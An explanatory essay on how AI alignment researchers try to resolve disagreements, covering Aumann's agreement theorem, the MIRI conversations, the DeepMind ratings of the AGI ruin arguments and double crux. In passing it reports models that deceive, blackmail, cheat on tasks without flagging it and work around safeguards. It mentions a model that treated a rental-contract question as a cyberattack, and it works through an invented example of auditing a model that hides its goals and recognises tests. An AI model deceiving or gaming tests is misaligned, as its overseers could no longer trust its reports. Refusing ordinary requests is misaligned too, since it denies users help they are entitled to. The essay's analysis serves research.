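# Methods for resolving technical disagreements among AI alignment researchers

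## Why shared evidence does not settle these disputes

Researchers in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend for them, disagree about how hard the problem is, how quickly AI will surpass human ability, and which safety methods will work. To resolve these disagreements, they have published dialogues, looked for the claims on which an opponent's position depends, mapped arguments, polled experts anonymously in rounds (the Delphi method), designed joint studies with people who hold the opposite view (adversarial collaboration), and placed bets. Most of these methods exist because reading the same papers has not settled the disagreements.

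One such dispute is whether the institutions that now build AI could align a system smarter than any human. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, thinks the problem "increasingly looks solvable". His evidence in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) comes mainly from automated audits, in which one model tries to get another to misbehave and a third grades the transcript. Claude models improved a good deal on these audits between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the same time. Leike acknowledges that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, but he thinks researchers only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they have reason to trust. He expects that they will still be able to read this model's work and that it can take on the harder problem.

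The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment for two decades, expects "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade (*The Problem*, 2024). Its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless there is an aggressive policy response. They doubt that even a well-funded crash programme would help, because too few people can tell a sound proposal from a fatal one, and whoever ran the programme would have to pick them out from others who have strong incentives to lie about their favourite ideas. They also reject plans to have unaligned AI systems do alignment research.

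Both sides are informed. Leike lists the deception, test-cheating and blackmail that worried him in earlier models, and MIRI quotes Leike. MIRI wrote before the audits Leike relies on, but those audits would not have changed its case much, because MIRI holds that no amount of behavioural testing could show a superintelligence to be friendly.

### Kinds of disagreement

Researchers disagree partly because they use "aligned" to mean different things. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, judged most current language models "pretty well aligned", though he is very worried about later ones. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, describes models that cheat on a task without flagging it, and whose work improves faster in appearance than in quality. Yet in the discussion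 under the post, people on both sides thought it very unlikely that current models are scheming against their developers. *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026), separates two senses of alignment, and a model could do well by one and badly by the other. Goal alignment is whether a system tries to accomplish what someone has asked of it. Value alignment is whether it holds to its principles when instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar.

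Other disagreements concern facts that someone can check, but the answers may become outdated. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, gives the example of a randomised trial by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In that trial, early-2025 AI tools seemed to make open-source programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to test late-2025 tools, the experiment broke down because programmers who feared being assigned to the group without AI dropped out or changed what they worked on. Anyone who knew only the original result had good evidence for a belief that was probably out of date.

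Researchers can also interpret the same evidence differently because they hold different causal models, meaning beliefs about what leads to what. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure, because new models are expensive, improve slowly during training and have so far improved smoothly, so none will suddenly gain a decisive advantage. MIRI holds that many of the problems that matter do not appear until a system is strong enough to be dangerous, and that developers must then solve them on the first critical try.

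Researchers who share the same evidence can still disagree because they started with different priors, which are hard to see. A prior is the probability a person assigns to a claim before taking some piece of evidence into account. People often set it from a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in comparable past cases, but researchers don't agree on which cases are comparable to superhuman AI. Someone who compares it to ordinary technology starts with a very different prior from someone who compares it, as MIRI does, to the arrival of a new intelligent species.

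Evidence moves a prior in proportion to its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one view than under another. In odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his credence in AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. Taking the midpoints, his odds fell by a factor of about 12. Someone who started at 90% and gave the same evidence the same weight would end at about 43%, more than six times Dalrymple's figure. That person may also reject the factor of 12. MIRI compares testing an AI that has no real chance of taking over to testing a candidate for office by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. If a dangerous system would pass an audit as easily as a safe one, the likelihood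 ratio of a pass is close to 1, and a pass should not change anyone's estimate. The weight of an audit result therefore depends on the causal model a researcher already holds, so more audits may do little to settle this dispute.

Values matter even where people agree on the probability of extinction. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, thinks safe AI is possible but says companies must make their systems "millions of times safer" to reach the level of risk people accept from technologies such as nuclear reactors. Two people could both put the chance of extinction at 5% and still disagree about whether anyone may run that risk for the sake of new medicines and material abundance, and no experiment on a neural network would be evidence for either side.

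Researchers call a claim a crux if changing your mind about it would change your mind about the main question. A crux can be too broad to be useful. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* describes the difficulty of alignment as a major crux behind the wide spread of expert estimates, which is true but close to restating the dispute. A narrower crux, suggested by Leike's plan, is whether people will be able to follow the work of a human-level AI researcher. If he came to doubt that, he would presumably lose much of his optimism.

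### What podcast guests disagree about

In *Why They Disagree* (first posted in 2025, revised in September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong tried to measure how often each kind of premise divides people. They studied the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show, from April 2018 to March 2026. Using language models, they extracted the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI risk and sorted the premises into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and evaluations. The scheme has no separate category for priors, so these would appear, if at all, as forecasts or causal claims.

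The researchers then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones. Where two conclusions conflicted, they looked for the root disagreements, which are incompatible claims that would remain even if another point were settled. Speakers state many facts, so a raw count of disagreements would be misleading. It is more useful to compare each kind of premise's share of all premises with its share of the root disagreements.

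| Kind of premise | Existential risk: premises | Existential risk: roots | Jobs: premises | Jobs: roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Evaluations | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

Definitions account for the small remainder, so the guests' disagreements about existential risk were mostly about how things work and what will happen. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many well-behaved AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether the historical record of countermeasures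 applies to a risk that allows no second chance. Koçak and colleagues describe the underlying split across all the guests as design against emergence, meaning whether AI is an artefact whose makers can anticipate what it does or a process that goes beyond what they can foresee.

In the debate about AI companions, by contrast, only about a quarter of the nominally opposed pairs contradicted each other. Evaluations made up 33.4% of the disagreements and 25.6% of the premises, but there were so few conclusions that the gap could be due to chance. Andrew Huberman, for example, questioned whether relief from an artificial partner counts as the good Eugenia Kuyda was measuring, without contesting her evidence that chatbots reduce loneliness.

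Podcast guests are not a representative sample of alignment researchers, and the arguments they give on air may not be the ones that persuaded them. Speakers also leave values unstated, so the language models had to infer 42.5% of the evaluative premises. But a 2023 adversarial collaboration, in which small groups of opposed experts held discussions for months, also traced their differences more to causal models and forecasts than to morals, and it produced little convergence. Koçak and colleagues conclude that accumulating evidence can update forecasts and critical tests can narrow causal disputes, while differences over definitions and values call for translation or negotiation.

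### Aumann's agreement theorem

Two well-informed people could resolve a disagreement by exchanging only their conclusions if they were ideal reasoners. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same priors, and their credences in an event are common knowledge, then those credences are equal, even when they rest on different information. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. The theorem also assumes that both update exactly as probability theory requires. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage that Econlib reprints, explain the intuition, which is that another person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows.

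To prove this, call the two people Alice and Bob, and let P be the narrowest event that is common knowledge between them. P splits exactly into situations that Alice can tell apart. Because her credence is common knowledge, it must be the same number, a, in each of them. Under the shared prior, the probability of the disputed event given P is an average of her credences in those situations, so it equals a. The same reasoning shows that this probability equals Bob's credence, b, so a = b.

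Aumann's illustration uses a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at the start. Alice tosses it once and sees heads, so her credence in heads on the next toss is 2/3. Bob tosses it once and sees tails, so his is 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, a single exchange may not be enough, because 2/3 could reflect one toss or four, but repeated exchanges still end in agreement. Aaronson showed in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) that two such reasoners can very probably get within a distance ε of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, or around a hundred bits for a gap of 0.1, however much each of them knows.

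In 2026, a commenter on Aaronson's blog post *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem* asked whether two people could just follow this procedure and agree about, for instance, a sudden AI takeoff. Aaronson replied that they could try, listed the conditions, and asked, "How often do you think those conditions are satisfied in practice?"

The assumptions of Aumann's agreement theorem all fail to some degree among alignment researchers. Their priors differ, for the reasons above. Aumann noted that reconciling two people's probabilities makes sense if they are implicitly exchanging information, but not if their priors differ innately. Conversation alone cannot resolve the part of a dispute that comes from such differences.

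The theorem's assumption of common knowledge also fails, partly because researchers state their credences so loosely. In 2023 Leike put the probability of an extinction-level catastrophe between 10% and 90%. Common knowledge also requires researchers to believe what they tell each other, and MIRI suspects many of them of deceiving themselves about their own proposals. When the blogger Scott Alexander and Steven Pinker exchanged open letters on AI danger in the autumn of 2026, Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, called Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonorable. Finally, the theorem applies only to credences in the same event, and two people who mean different things by "aligned" are not estimating the probability of the same event.

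Aumann pointed out that people who respect each other's intelligence may still suspect each other of systematically biased reasoning. Once Alice thinks Bob ignores unwelcome news, she can no longer treat his stated probability as a summary of what he knows.

### Speculation and established science

Even if discussion does not bring researchers' credences together, evidence might still become strong enough to outweigh their priors. Ajeya Cotra regards this as the purpose of science. She argues that scientific institutions, like courts, exclude good evidence on principle. This makes them much slower to reach the truth than a perfect reasoner would be, but it lets them produce facts that people can accept whatever their priors. She calls a claim speculative if it has not been through this process, even though it may be true. For example, Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon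 dioxide emissions in 1896, some eighty years before anything close to a scientific consensus. Cotra considers the arguments about superintelligence speculative in the same sense. She thinks society is right to treat speculative and established claims differently, because looser standards would be more likely to produce vaccine bans than careful AI rules.

AI changes faster than researchers can study it, as METR's broken trial showed, and Cotra thinks the conservative norms of science have "a serious chance of getting us killed". She still believes that a consensus strong enough to support serious technical standards could form in time. Researchers used to argue about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without a human in the loop, and those questions are now settled. There are thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and working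 around safeguards. A consensus is a set of facts that the relevant scientists agree on, and progress in AI is producing new facts quickly.

Cotra's examples are only partly encouraging, because those questions were settled after companies built the systems and everyone could see what they did. The question of what a superhuman system would do can't yet be settled this way, and Leike himself says that alignment researchers are still working "on easy mode". Geoffrey Irving, who puts the chance that everyone dies from smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, titled a 2026 essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*. Whether consensus can form in time depends largely on how much weaker systems reveal about stronger ones, which is one of the points Leike and MIRI dispute.

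### Four results a method can have

A method for handling disagreement can succeed in one respect and fail in another, so it helps to keep four results apart:

- The parties locate the dispute: they find the particular claim on which they differ, and can say what kind of claim it is.
- Their credences converge, so that the gap between them is smaller afterwards.
- The answer they reach proves correct.
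- Onlookers learn something, whether or not the parties budge.

The podcast study aimed at locating disputes for the benefit of onlookers, and the people in dispute took no part in it.

Researchers can agree without being accurate. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin in private, and the question is whether the two coins match. Whatever their own coin shows, each assigns a probability of 1/2, so they satisfy every condition of Aumann's theorem and agree at once. Had they shown each other the coins, they would have been certain of the answer. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) therefore distinguishes agreement from reaching the belief that full sharing of information would produce, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists the conditions under which an agreed estimate is roughly correct as an open question. People can also agree on a falsehood for other reasons, such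 as deferring to whoever sounds most confident. Nobody can yet check claims about AI systems that do not exist, so a method's accuracy has to be judged from its record on questions whose answers can be checked.

The same problem arises in scalable oversight, which covers methods of supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot check unaided. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. The judge is an onlooker who must learn enough from the exchange to pick the right answer.

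## Public dialogues between alignment researchers

Two researchers who disagree can argue in public, with few rules, and publish what they said. Alignment researchers have done this since at least 2008, and the track record of these dialogues is the baseline for judging more elaborate methods.

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, debated in blog posts whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that a single project would overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, Hanson expected slower growth shared among many organisations, and neither persuaded the other.

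Yudkowsky later thought that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, had settled part of the question. He discussed it with Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, in the first of their 2021 chat logs. Yudkowsky recalled that Hanson had expected AI to need separate training in many specific domains, whereas GPT-3 had a simpler design and generalised more widely than even Yudkowsky had argued at the time. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 favoured Yudkowsky's view over Hanson's, but he also counted it as evidence against Yudkowsky, because it could do a range of reasoning tasks without seeming to pursue goals. Hanson was still arguing the question in 2024, in *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira debate AI x-risk*, which Shapira, a podcaster, described as picking up where the 2008 exchange had left off.

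### The MIRI conversations

In the autumn of 2021, MIRI opened several Discord channels for Eliezer Yudkowsky and other researchers to debate how hard alignment is and how abruptly AI will become powerful. Richard Ngo debated Yudkowsky first, with MIRI's Nate Soares moderating. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra, Rohin Shah, Carl Shulman, Holden Karnofsky, Beth Barnes, Jaan Tallinn and Rob Bensinger joined later. Ngo and Soares wrote running summaries in shared documents, and MIRI published the chats almost unedited. The last log, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, came out in March 2022.

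When Yudkowsky reread the first log, he noticed that the format often made him look as if he was dodging Ngo's questions. Ngo had come with questions to ask, while Yudkowsky had come with guesses about where Ngo was stuck and points he wanted to make. He thought it would have been better if both had stated their positions first. He also asked readers not to report any argument in the log as his main one, because he chooses his arguments to suit the person he is talking to. Readers whose doubts differ from Ngo's might therefore find little in the log that addresses them.

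Ngo began by granting that aligning arbitrarily capable AI seems very difficult for humans. He was more optimistic than Yudkowsky partly because he thought AI systems would at some point do most of the work, which is close to the plan Leike defended in 2026.

Yudkowsky replied that once anyone had built AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), he expected at best three months to two years before too many groups had it and one of them destroyed the world. He said someone would have to use an early AGI to prevent that, which he calls a pivotal act. His stand-in example was building self-replicating nanomachines that melt all GPUs, the chips that AI runs on.

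Ngo suggested a different pivotal act: having the AI make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky said this would take an AI that could write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He considered such an AI even more dangerous than one that engineers nanosystems. Ngo replied, "Okay, this seems like a crux on my end," fourteen minutes after his opening question.

Ngo and Yudkowsky spent the next hour debating whether a system trained mainly to make predictions could understand the world much better than people do and still be much less agentic, meaning less disposed to act in pursuit of goals. Ngo proposed that it could. Yudkowsky thought the two abilities have too much in common for a system to have one without the other. He argued that nobody could build a system that drives red cars very well but has no basic ability to drive blue ones, and he saw solving hard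 problems and steering the world as similarly close.

Yudkowsky conceded that a shallow system with a huge memory for patterns of proof might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach without becoming dangerous, but he denied that alignment research is much like that task. Ngo then argued that evolution had optimised human brains very little for science and much more for things that resemble taking over the world. He concluded that an AI as good as Einstein at science should be significantly easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world.

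Yudkowsky accepted that as literally true "in a certain broad sense", but said Ngo would overestimate the gap until he knew what the two abilities have in common. Ngo suggested discussing this. Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't had much luck explaining it to Ngo or anyone else.

The argument stalled at this point. Yudkowsky said that Ngo could recognise the bias in his estimates without knowing the specifics. But Ngo had no reason to correct his estimates unless he already believed that the two abilities share a deep core, which was what they were arguing about. Without that belief, he could only have deferred to Yudkowsky's judgment.

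On 25 September, after spending much of the discussion questioning Yudkowsky's views, Ngo tried another approach and wrote out his own. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he started from the claim that AI had met several "grand challenges", such as chess, with systems far less general than people had expected to need. In a later log, Ngo asked Yudkowsky how to proceed if explaining Yudkowsky's model directly would be the wrong move.

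They did manage to describe the disagreement in more general terms. Both thought that a large amount of consequentialism, meaning the selection of actions for their outcomes, is very dangerous in an AI. They differed over how much that abstraction predicts about what happens before AI reaches that level. In a further exchange with Yudkowsky, Ngo argued that the messiness of the real world predictably makes such abstractions less applicable, while Yudkowsky thought that good abstractions still apply. Ngo later wrote that more debate would probably run into the same underlying difference, and that it would be more productive for people to immerse themselves in Yudkowsky's worldview until they could derive his conclusions and explain them in new ways.

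Christiano offered another explanation of why these arguments stall. Yudkowsky believes in strong regularities that hold across almost all possible futures, so when someone describes a hopeful future that breaks one of them, he considers it very unlikely. The other person considers it improbable only because any detailed scenario is. Asking each side for its most likely future doesn't help, because both consider every specific future improbable.

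The dialogue between Yudkowsky and Christiano was about takeoff speed, or how abruptly AI will go from moderately useful to far beyond human ability. Christiano expects fairly continuous progress and forecasts it from past trends and the amount of effort going into a field. Yudkowsky listed cases that he thought had not looked continuous at the time, including the evolution of humans from apes, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Christiano disputed several of them. In the log by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, the discussion turned to finding something to bet on, and Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually settled on competition mathematics.

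### Who changed their minds

No participant in these conversations is on record as giving up a main position because of them. One commenter on a later discussion of the field's disagreements wrote that the effort had produced good work and shifted many readers' views, but had not really changed the minds of the people arguing.

A small survey posted under the takeoff discussion asked readers to rate their views before and after reading it, on a scale from 1 (full agreement with Christiano) to 9 (full agreement with Yudkowsky). Among 35 respondents, the mean rose from 5.2 to 6.06 and the median from 5 to 7.

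This is weak evidence that readers learned anything. The respondents chose to answer, and they had read a long post in the middle of a series and then its comments. Their views may also have shifted because of how much each man argued. One reader pointed out that Yudkowsky had made many arguments and Christiano almost none, because Christiano was mostly trying to state each side's beliefs precisely enough to bet on them. Another reader was so confused about the two positions that he had not changed his views at all.

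Someone who updates as probability theory requires can't expect in advance to move towards a particular side. If they know that a one-sided case will persuade them, they should already have adjusted their view to allow for it. A commenter made this point about the survey and added that most people don't allow for arguments they haven't heard, so they predictably move towards whatever they read. People could therefore shift towards the person who argued most, whether or not that person was right.

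### Rating arguments one at a time

Researchers can also respond to an opponent's case point by point. In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of 43 reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, known as the "AGI ruin" arguments. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* then reported how far eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, agreed with each one.

The researchers who rated the list agreed with much of it, including the claims that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over and that some problems first appear only in dangerous domains. They disagreed most about strategy. Most of them rejected the idea that a small group must carry out a pivotal act, and thought that regulation or cooperation between laboratories might end the period of danger instead. Rating the list made them address the need for a pivotal act directly, whereas in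 2021 Yudkowsky had relied on it from the start and Ngo had proposed a different act without disputing it.

The team then identified cruxes in the arguments that had divided it most. These included whether AI would become useful for alignment research before it became capable of advanced deception, and whether its capabilities would increase smoothly. Both questions are narrower than whether alignment is hard, and researchers can at least look for evidence about them in weaker systems.

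The team also noticed a flaw in its method. People often accepted an argument as stated but disagreed about how much it mattered for the risk from AGI, and they recorded that mixture as "mostly agree", "unclear" or "mostly disagree". These are some examples from their comments:

| Argument | Rating | Reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Human ability is no upper limit for AI | Agree | Progress need not be discontinuous |
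| Some problems first appear only in dangerous domains | Mostly agree | Researchers can create similar problems in safe settings |
| Seeing that a system plans to kill us would not tell us how to build a stronger one that doesn't | Mostly agree | Such a discovery would transform the debate about AI risk |

The ratings alone make the raters seem much closer to Yudkowsky's views than they were. The team concluded that it should have collected two scores, one for whether the statement is true and one for whether it has the implications Yudkowsky draws from it.

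Some people rated Yudkowsky's original text and others rated summaries of one or two sentences, so they were not always judging the same claim. The team also sorted the ratings for each argument from agreement to disagreement to keep them anonymous, which prevents readers from tracing one person's answers across arguments. Several raters agreed with later arguments only on the condition that an earlier one held, so readers can't tell how much of the disagreement came from rejecting a single premise.

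### Yudkowsky and Irving on scalable oversight

In August 2026, Yudkowsky had a 90-minute public dialogue with Geoffrey Irving at the alignment conference ILIAD III. Irving had been chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute and now holds the same post at Resolution, a new organisation that works on aligning superintelligence. The audience laughed when Yudkowsky announced that they would try to resolve all their open disagreements in the next hour.

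He then proposed that they start with a survey, taking turns stating beliefs they held and suspected the other might reject. The other person would show how much they disagreed by the height of their hand, from near the floor for very low disagreement to held high for very high. They would choose a topic to pursue in depth only after the survey. This procedure avoids the mismatch of 2021 because both people state positions, and a claim takes only a few seconds to test.

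*Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that Irving signalled high disagreement with Yudkowsky's first claim, that aligning a superintelligence is "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". But Irving gives extinction roughly even odds, so he seems to think that those institutions could succeed but may well fail. Someone who compared only the two men's probabilities of extinction would have missed that distinction.

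They then discussed how Resolution's work is supposed to help and examined scalable oversight in depth. Irving set out his case at length in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit. AI companies plan to have models help supervise themselves as they become stronger, and Irving thinks this could work but finds it "very dicey". All the evidence so far comes from models below human level in many ways, and he thinks their behaviour may change as they pass that level.

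Irving is wary of relying on good behaviour to carry over to new situations, partly because of Sparrow, a DeepMind model he worked on around 2022. Sparrow had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions, but after the team also trained it on poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. The interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that more capable models should generalise better. Irving said that they may, but that developers rely on this too heavily. He added that Claude Fable had recently treated his question about a rental contract as a possible cyberattack.

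Irving proposes instead to study superintelligence before it exists, using theory and small experiments. Researchers would mathematically model an AI with superhuman abilities and check whether a given oversight method still works on it. If the method failed, they would look for a repair, test it on a small scale and pass it to the companies. One known obstacle is the obfuscated argument, a flawed argument with so many hard steps that even an opposing AI can't efficiently find the flaw.

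Yudkowsky had argued against such plans before. In 2021 he told Ngo that an AI able to solve alignment would already be operating in an extremely dangerous regime. In the 2022 list he argued that no output people can check is powerful enough to save the world, and that sufficiently intelligent systems can probably act as a single agent even when people set them against each other. If so, a judge could not rely on one AI to expose another's lies. Some DeepMind raters rejected the argument about checkable outputs, one of them arguing that verifying a solution is easier than finding one.

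Irving and Yudkowsky share more premises than Irving's raised hand suggests. Irving thinks an AI with long-term plans would tend to seek power and preserve itself, and he says the right time to slow down has already passed. They disagree about whether research can produce a trustworthy oversight method, and no existing result settles the question. Irving says that nobody can yet prove scalable oversight would work even in a toy setting, and that there is no good solution to obfuscated arguments. Even with such a proof, Yudkowsky could question whether the toy setting captures what makes a real superintelligence dangerous.

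### Kokotajlo and Erdil on an intelligence explosion

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel expected a debate when he brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, but they agreed on much more than he expected (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel, 2026). Both thought that society needs a workable plan for a transformation of this size, and that antagonising China is a mistake if a global treaty may be necessary.

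Some of the apparent disagreement came from a misunderstanding. Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that people will probably lose control to misaligned AI in a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially.

Erdil and Kokotajlo still disagreed mainly about the probability of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at over 50%. Erdil attributed the gap to their views on a software-only singularity, in which AI systems with a fixed supply of chips keep finding more efficient ways to do AI research, and each improvement speeds up the next. He thought there was too little evidence to assign this a high probability.

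A shared forecast like this lets onlookers work out in advance how much the outcome should change their views. Suppose Kokotajlo's figure is exactly 50%, against Erdil's 20%. If the explosion happens before 2029, the likelihood ratio favours Kokotajlo's view by 50 to 20, or 2.5. If it does not, the ratio favours Erdil's by 80 to 50, or 1.6. In that case, after two years of waiting, someone who began undecided between the two would give Erdil's view a credence of only about 62%.

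Patel therefore also asked for predictions about 2027. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence that year. Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, expected AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Another crux Patel named was whether AI systems that vastly outnumber and outthink people will treat them well, and how much it matters that current systems mostly seem nice. Forecasts about games or laundry have little bearing on that crux.

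### Locating a dispute without ending it

Open dialogue is most reliable at locating the dispute, one of the four results a method can have. Ngo and Yudkowsky found a crux within 15 minutes, and Erdil named the software-only singularity in his first answer. Onlookers probably learn something, though the reader survey can't distinguish learning from ordinary persuasion. There is little evidence that the parties' credences converge. Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed on a good deal, but nobody recorded their views before they met, so they may have agreed already.

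Knowing each other for years does not seem to help researchers resolve disagreements much either. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, sketched their disagreement about generalisation on blackboards at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Irving still disagrees with the companies about it.

People change their views over the years, but it is hard to credit a dialogue for that. Christiano argued for continuous progress in 2021. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, by November 2026 he saw a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year. Five years of rapid AI progress are more likely to explain this forecast than Yudkowsky's arguments in a chat channel. The forecast sounds abrupt, but it is also compatible with a continuous, very steep trend.

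Dialogues also provide almost no evidence about whose claims are accurate. Most of the claims were about systems that did not exist. Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that GPT-3 was evidence for Yudkowsky's view over Hanson's, but they disagreed about what it meant for their own dispute about agency.

One commenter objected that researchers have not tried dialogue hard enough to conclude that it fails. He argued that two experts from very different schools should not expect to agree after talking for about a week, and that with stakes this high, a pair of them could work only on the dispute for six months. But Ngo and Yudkowsky had found the crux within minutes. They stalled because Yudkowsky had no way to convey why he believed his side of it, not because they lacked time.

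## Double crux in conversation

Ngo found a crux in his 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky without following any procedure. Double crux is a technique for finding one deliberately and checking that it matters to both people. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs reasoning workshops, developed the technique, and Duncan Sabien published a description of it in 2016.

The technique's main goal is to find the source of a disagreement. In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Sabien counts a conversation as a success once both people accept the same if-then statements. They might agree, for instance, that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying and should not otherwise. They may still disagree about whether uniforms prevent bullying, but now they know what evidence to look for.

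### The procedure

CFAR's handbook gives five steps: find a disagreement, operationalise it, look for double cruxes, check them by imagining that each side is right, and repeat. The example below is invented, but it is based on a worry raised in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, which argues that it could be hard to know whether safety research has reduced the risk from AI.

Alice and Bob work at the same AI company. Alice thinks evaluations can detect a model that hides its goals, and Bob thinks they can't. "Detect" is vague, so they agree to discuss a more concrete claim: if a model were hiding a goal, auditors with two weeks and full access to the model would find out at least nine times in ten. Alice's credence in this claim is 80% and Bob's is 25%. They also tie the claim to the decision of whether the company should let its next model work unsupervised after it passes such an audit.

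Eli Tyre, who has taught double crux more than anyone else associated with CFAR, estimates that about half of disagreements disappear once people make them specific (*Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*).

Alice and Bob still disagree, so each separately writes down what would change their mind, which keeps them from anchoring on each other's reasons. They then compare lists and ask each other whether they believe each claim, and whether being wrong about it would change their answer to the main question.

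| Claim | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Some current models already hide goals | Doubts it; would keep her answer either way | Believes it; would keep his answer either way |
| A model that hides its goals can nearly always tell when it is in a test | Doubts it; would keep her answer if it were true | Believes it; would change his answer if it were false |
| Auditors can find a hidden goal in a model's internal activity, even if its behaviour gives nothing away | Believes it; would change her answer if it were false | Doubts it; would change his answer if it were true |

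They disagree about what an audit would find if a model hid its goals, so whether current models already do this is not a crux for either of them. Without the second question, they could easily have spent the afternoon arguing about current models.

Whether a model can recognise a test is a crux for Bob but not for Alice. If it couldn't, Bob would expect it to pursue its goal in front of the auditors, who would catch it. Alice thinks models would miss some tests, but she isn't relying on that, because she expects the auditors to find the goal by looking inside the model. The claim may still be worth discussing, since Bob would change his mind if he were wrong about it, but Alice won't change hers if he is right.

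Whether auditors can find the goal inside the model is a double crux. If they can't, Alice would have to count on the model failing to recognise tests, and she doubts this would happen often enough for the auditors to succeed nine times in ten. If they can find it, Bob no longer cares whether the model recognises tests.

Before they go on, CFAR would have them spend some time imagining that each side of the double crux is true, and watch for hesitation. Alice might notice that she would still trust the audit even if nobody could read the model's internal activity, which would mean she left a reason off her list.

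Alice and Bob then repeat the process on the new question. Alice believes auditors can find hidden goals because their tools have found goals that researchers planted in models. Bob suspects that a goal nobody planted would look different. Their next double crux is whether tools that find planted goals also find unplanted ones.

They can design a test of that. One team trains ten ordinary models and ten with flawed rewards that teach them unintended goals. A second team audits all twenty without knowing which are which. Before the audit, Alice says she will change her mind if the auditors catch five or fewer of the ten models with unintended goals, and Bob says he will change his if they catch at least nine and raise no more than one false alarm.

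Real conversations rarely follow the five steps in order, and Tyre does not endorse trying to make them do so. He finds that people more often reach a double crux by checking whether a point their partner has just made is also a crux for them than by listing cruxes privately. *The Basic Double Crux pattern*, also by Tyre, gives a facilitator four moves. The facilitator restates Bob's point until Bob accepts the wording, asks Bob whether he would change his mind if the point were false, asks Alice whether she believes it, and asks Alice whether she would change her mind if it were true. Each move can take fifteen minutes. Tyre prefers to set aside at least four hours, most of which goes to dealing with defensiveness and translating what one person says into terms the other uses.

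### Preconditions and supporting practices

CFAR lists four preconditions:

- Each person takes seriously the possibility that they are the one who is wrong.
- They assume good faith, meaning that the other person has come to their beliefs through experiences that could have led anyone there.
- They believe that a well-defined question has a true answer, even if nobody can find it in practice.
- They are curious, about the truth or at least about how the other person thinks.

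In what CFAR calls the strong version, both people know the technique and have agreed to use it. In the weak version only one of them knows it, and a suggestion to discuss the reasons for their beliefs can sound like a trap to the other. CFAR advises the person who knows the technique to go first, by explaining their own reasoning and saying what would prove it wrong. Tyre is less strict about preconditions and thinks a conversation can succeed even when people are defensive, though it takes extra skill.

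Good faith may be the hardest of the four prerequisites for alignment researchers to meet. Anyone who suspects Bob of deceiving himself has little reason to trust his list of cruxes, and MIRI suspects many of its opponents of self-deception.

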